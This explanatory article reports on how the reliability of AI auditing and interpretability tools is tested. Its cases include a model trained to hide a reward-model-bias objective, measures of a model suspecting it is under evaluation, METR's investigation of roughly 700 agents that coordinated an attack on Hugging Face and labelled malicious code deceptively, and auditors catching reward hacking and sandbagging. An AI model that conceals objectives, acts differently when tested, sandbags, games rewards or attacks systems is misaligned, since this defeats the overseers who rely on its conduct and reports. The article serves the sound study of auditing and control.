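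Anthropic reports that the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time when it had activation descriptions but no access to the training data. Without the descriptions, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful audit, it prompted the model for a recipe, saw that the recipe included chocolate, and found a description that mentioned known biases of reward models.

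The experiments with secret words gave some reason to worry that a tool trained on a model's activations would learn to miss what the model hides, but here the tool revealed the secret at least some of the time. Its training texts did not include the invented study, but it started as a copy of the altered model, whose weights already encoded the study. An investigator of a real model could also start the tool as a copy of that model.

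In other respects, the auditor had help that a real investigator would lack. The researchers told it to find the root cause of the model's misalignment, so it knew there was something to find. They read activations from just before the middle of the network because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias there. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Since the target in these audits always had a hidden objective, the success rates do not show how often the auditor would report a hidden objective in a model that had none.

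The grader was also a model, Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the model's instructions until its verdicts matched theirs. This is a sensible way to build a grader, but the match on those 22 reports is not an independent test of it.

The descriptions still raised the auditor's success rate when it could search all the training data. They added nothing when it could search only the data from the first stage, where it often found the invented study almost immediately. They also did not significantly increase the number of individual biases it found. They seem to have mainly helped the auditor connect a known quirk to its cause. Anthropic calls the exercise "a toy model of misalignment" and interprets the results cautiously.

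### When only the direction is known

Sometimes researchers cannot plant a known answer but can change the answer in a known direction. The bank may not know how heavily its classifier relies on postcode, but that reliance should fall if the bank scrambles half the postcodes and retrains the classifier, so a measure of reliance that rises has failed the test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this approach to check whether activation descriptions can reveal that Claude Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, and it may not mention the suspicion. For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from the model's responses and obtained a description of the activation at each. A transcript counted if a grading model found at least one description that referred to an evaluation. The grader agreed with two of the researchers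 on 97% of 186 descriptions they had graded by hand.

They tried to change the strength of the suspicion in three ways:

- They compared evaluations with real use. The measure flagged two of 50 ordinary transcripts (4%) from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion.
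- They altered the model's activations directly, by adding or subtracting a direction associated with being in a test. On all six evaluations they tried, adding it raised the rate and subtracting it lowered the rate.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. A formal chemistry question, for example, became a message from somebody who had just made a compound in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although some of the differences could be chance.

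The measure therefore moves in the right direction, but it is not calibrated. A rate of 20% does not mean that the model suspects a test 20% of the time, because the rate depends on the arbitrary choice to sample 50 tokens and count a transcript if any description mentions a test. If each description has an independent 1% chance of mentioning a test, about 40% of transcripts will count with 50 sampled tokens, but only about 10% with ten.

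The measure can also miss suspicions that the model states openly. In an evaluation that gives the model a chance to blackmail someone, it voiced suspicion more often than the descriptions showed. The remarks were a small part of very long responses, so the randomly chosen tokens rarely came from them, and even the descriptions of tokens near the remarks did not mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

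The 4% background rate is also a rough estimate. It comes from two cases out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 14%, so an evaluation at 6% or 7% may not differ from ordinary programming. The difference is clearer for two evaluations where Anthropic reports rates of 16% and 26%. The first is a test of destructive actions, and the second is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems.

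A harder problem is that each manipulation changes more than the model's suspicion. Evaluation prompts have a recognisable style, and the verbalizer described one text as "consistent with swebench task format". It may have detected that format in the activation even if the target did not infer that it was being tested. Rewriting a prompt to be more realistic removes the style along with any reason for suspicion. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem, but the researchers derived the direction they added from a prompt that told the model it was being tested, so the descriptions may just reflect what the researchers put in. Together, the results are good evidence that the descriptions pick up information about testing, but weaker evidence that the model believed it was being tested.

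### AI readers in a real investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on cybersecurity tasks found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reconstructs what the agents did and why. METR's two investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They could not read all this in six days at OpenAI, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol read it.

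The investigators checked samples by hand and found errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow without the surrounding context, so METR expects other errors remain.

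The readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One of the attackers had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under labels such as "isolated diagnostics", and the agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent, running a similar model, review the episode, it suggested that the first account might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. METR found no specific case of a reader lying, but was not confident that it would have detected one.

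Two of METR's checks worked like controls, comparing the readers' material with an independent record. The first tested whether the transcripts were complete. The investigators picked 100 random messages and looked for the action that had sent each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of these to the 285 or so transcripts they had at the time. OpenAI later traced six of the same 15, so the check had missed some matches, but either result meant that most of the relevant transcripts were missing. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, and METR estimates that the agents in it were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The second check tested the investigators' method for estimating when each action took place against the exact times of 20 actions.

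These checks cover completeness and timing. They could not show whether a reader had correctly described an agent's reasons, where METR was most worried about bias. One way to test that would be to mix in a few dozen unmarked transcripts with known misconduct and motives, and count how many the readers describe correctly.

### From planted cases to natural ones

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) ran a related test on transcripts that people at METR had already labelled. At a threshold that flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating to get a higher score) and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). METR had planted most of the sandbagging by telling a model to sabotage its task, then editing the instruction out of the model's written reasoning.

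Those figures would differ in ordinary use, where misconduct is rarer. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. An auditor with the same error rates would catch 80 of them and also flag 4,995 transcripts without any, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but not where catching nearly every case is essential. The labels include only misconduct that human reviewers recognised, and an auditor may do worse on the kinds they missed.

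Success on planted cases may not carry over to natural ones. A planted fault usually has one cause that its designers can describe in a sentence, and they often know where in the network to look for it. A fault that arises in ordinary training may have several partial causes, or none that can be described briefly. But planted cases can also be harder. Researchers trained the altered Claude Haiku 3.5 to conceal its objective, whereas a model with an accidental fault may do nothing to hide it. An auditor that fails on a planted case might therefore still succeed on a natural one.

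Investigators occasionally discover the cause of a fault that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that activation descriptions mentioned the language well before the model used it, often before anything in the prompt could have suggested it. They guessed that somebody had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, then searched the training data and found such examples. This is better evidence than another planted fault would provide, because nobody had designed the problem to be discoverable. However, a single success cannot show how often descriptions lead investigators to look for a cause that does not exist.

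The bank can make planted cases more informative by varying their strength. It could train a series of classifiers in which a listed postcode reverses 40%, 10% or 2% of decisions, mix them with classifiers that don't use postcode, and record which ones the auditor flags. If the auditor catches the dependence at 40% but not at 2%, it could fail to flag the real classifier even if postcode decides 20 of every 1,000 applications.
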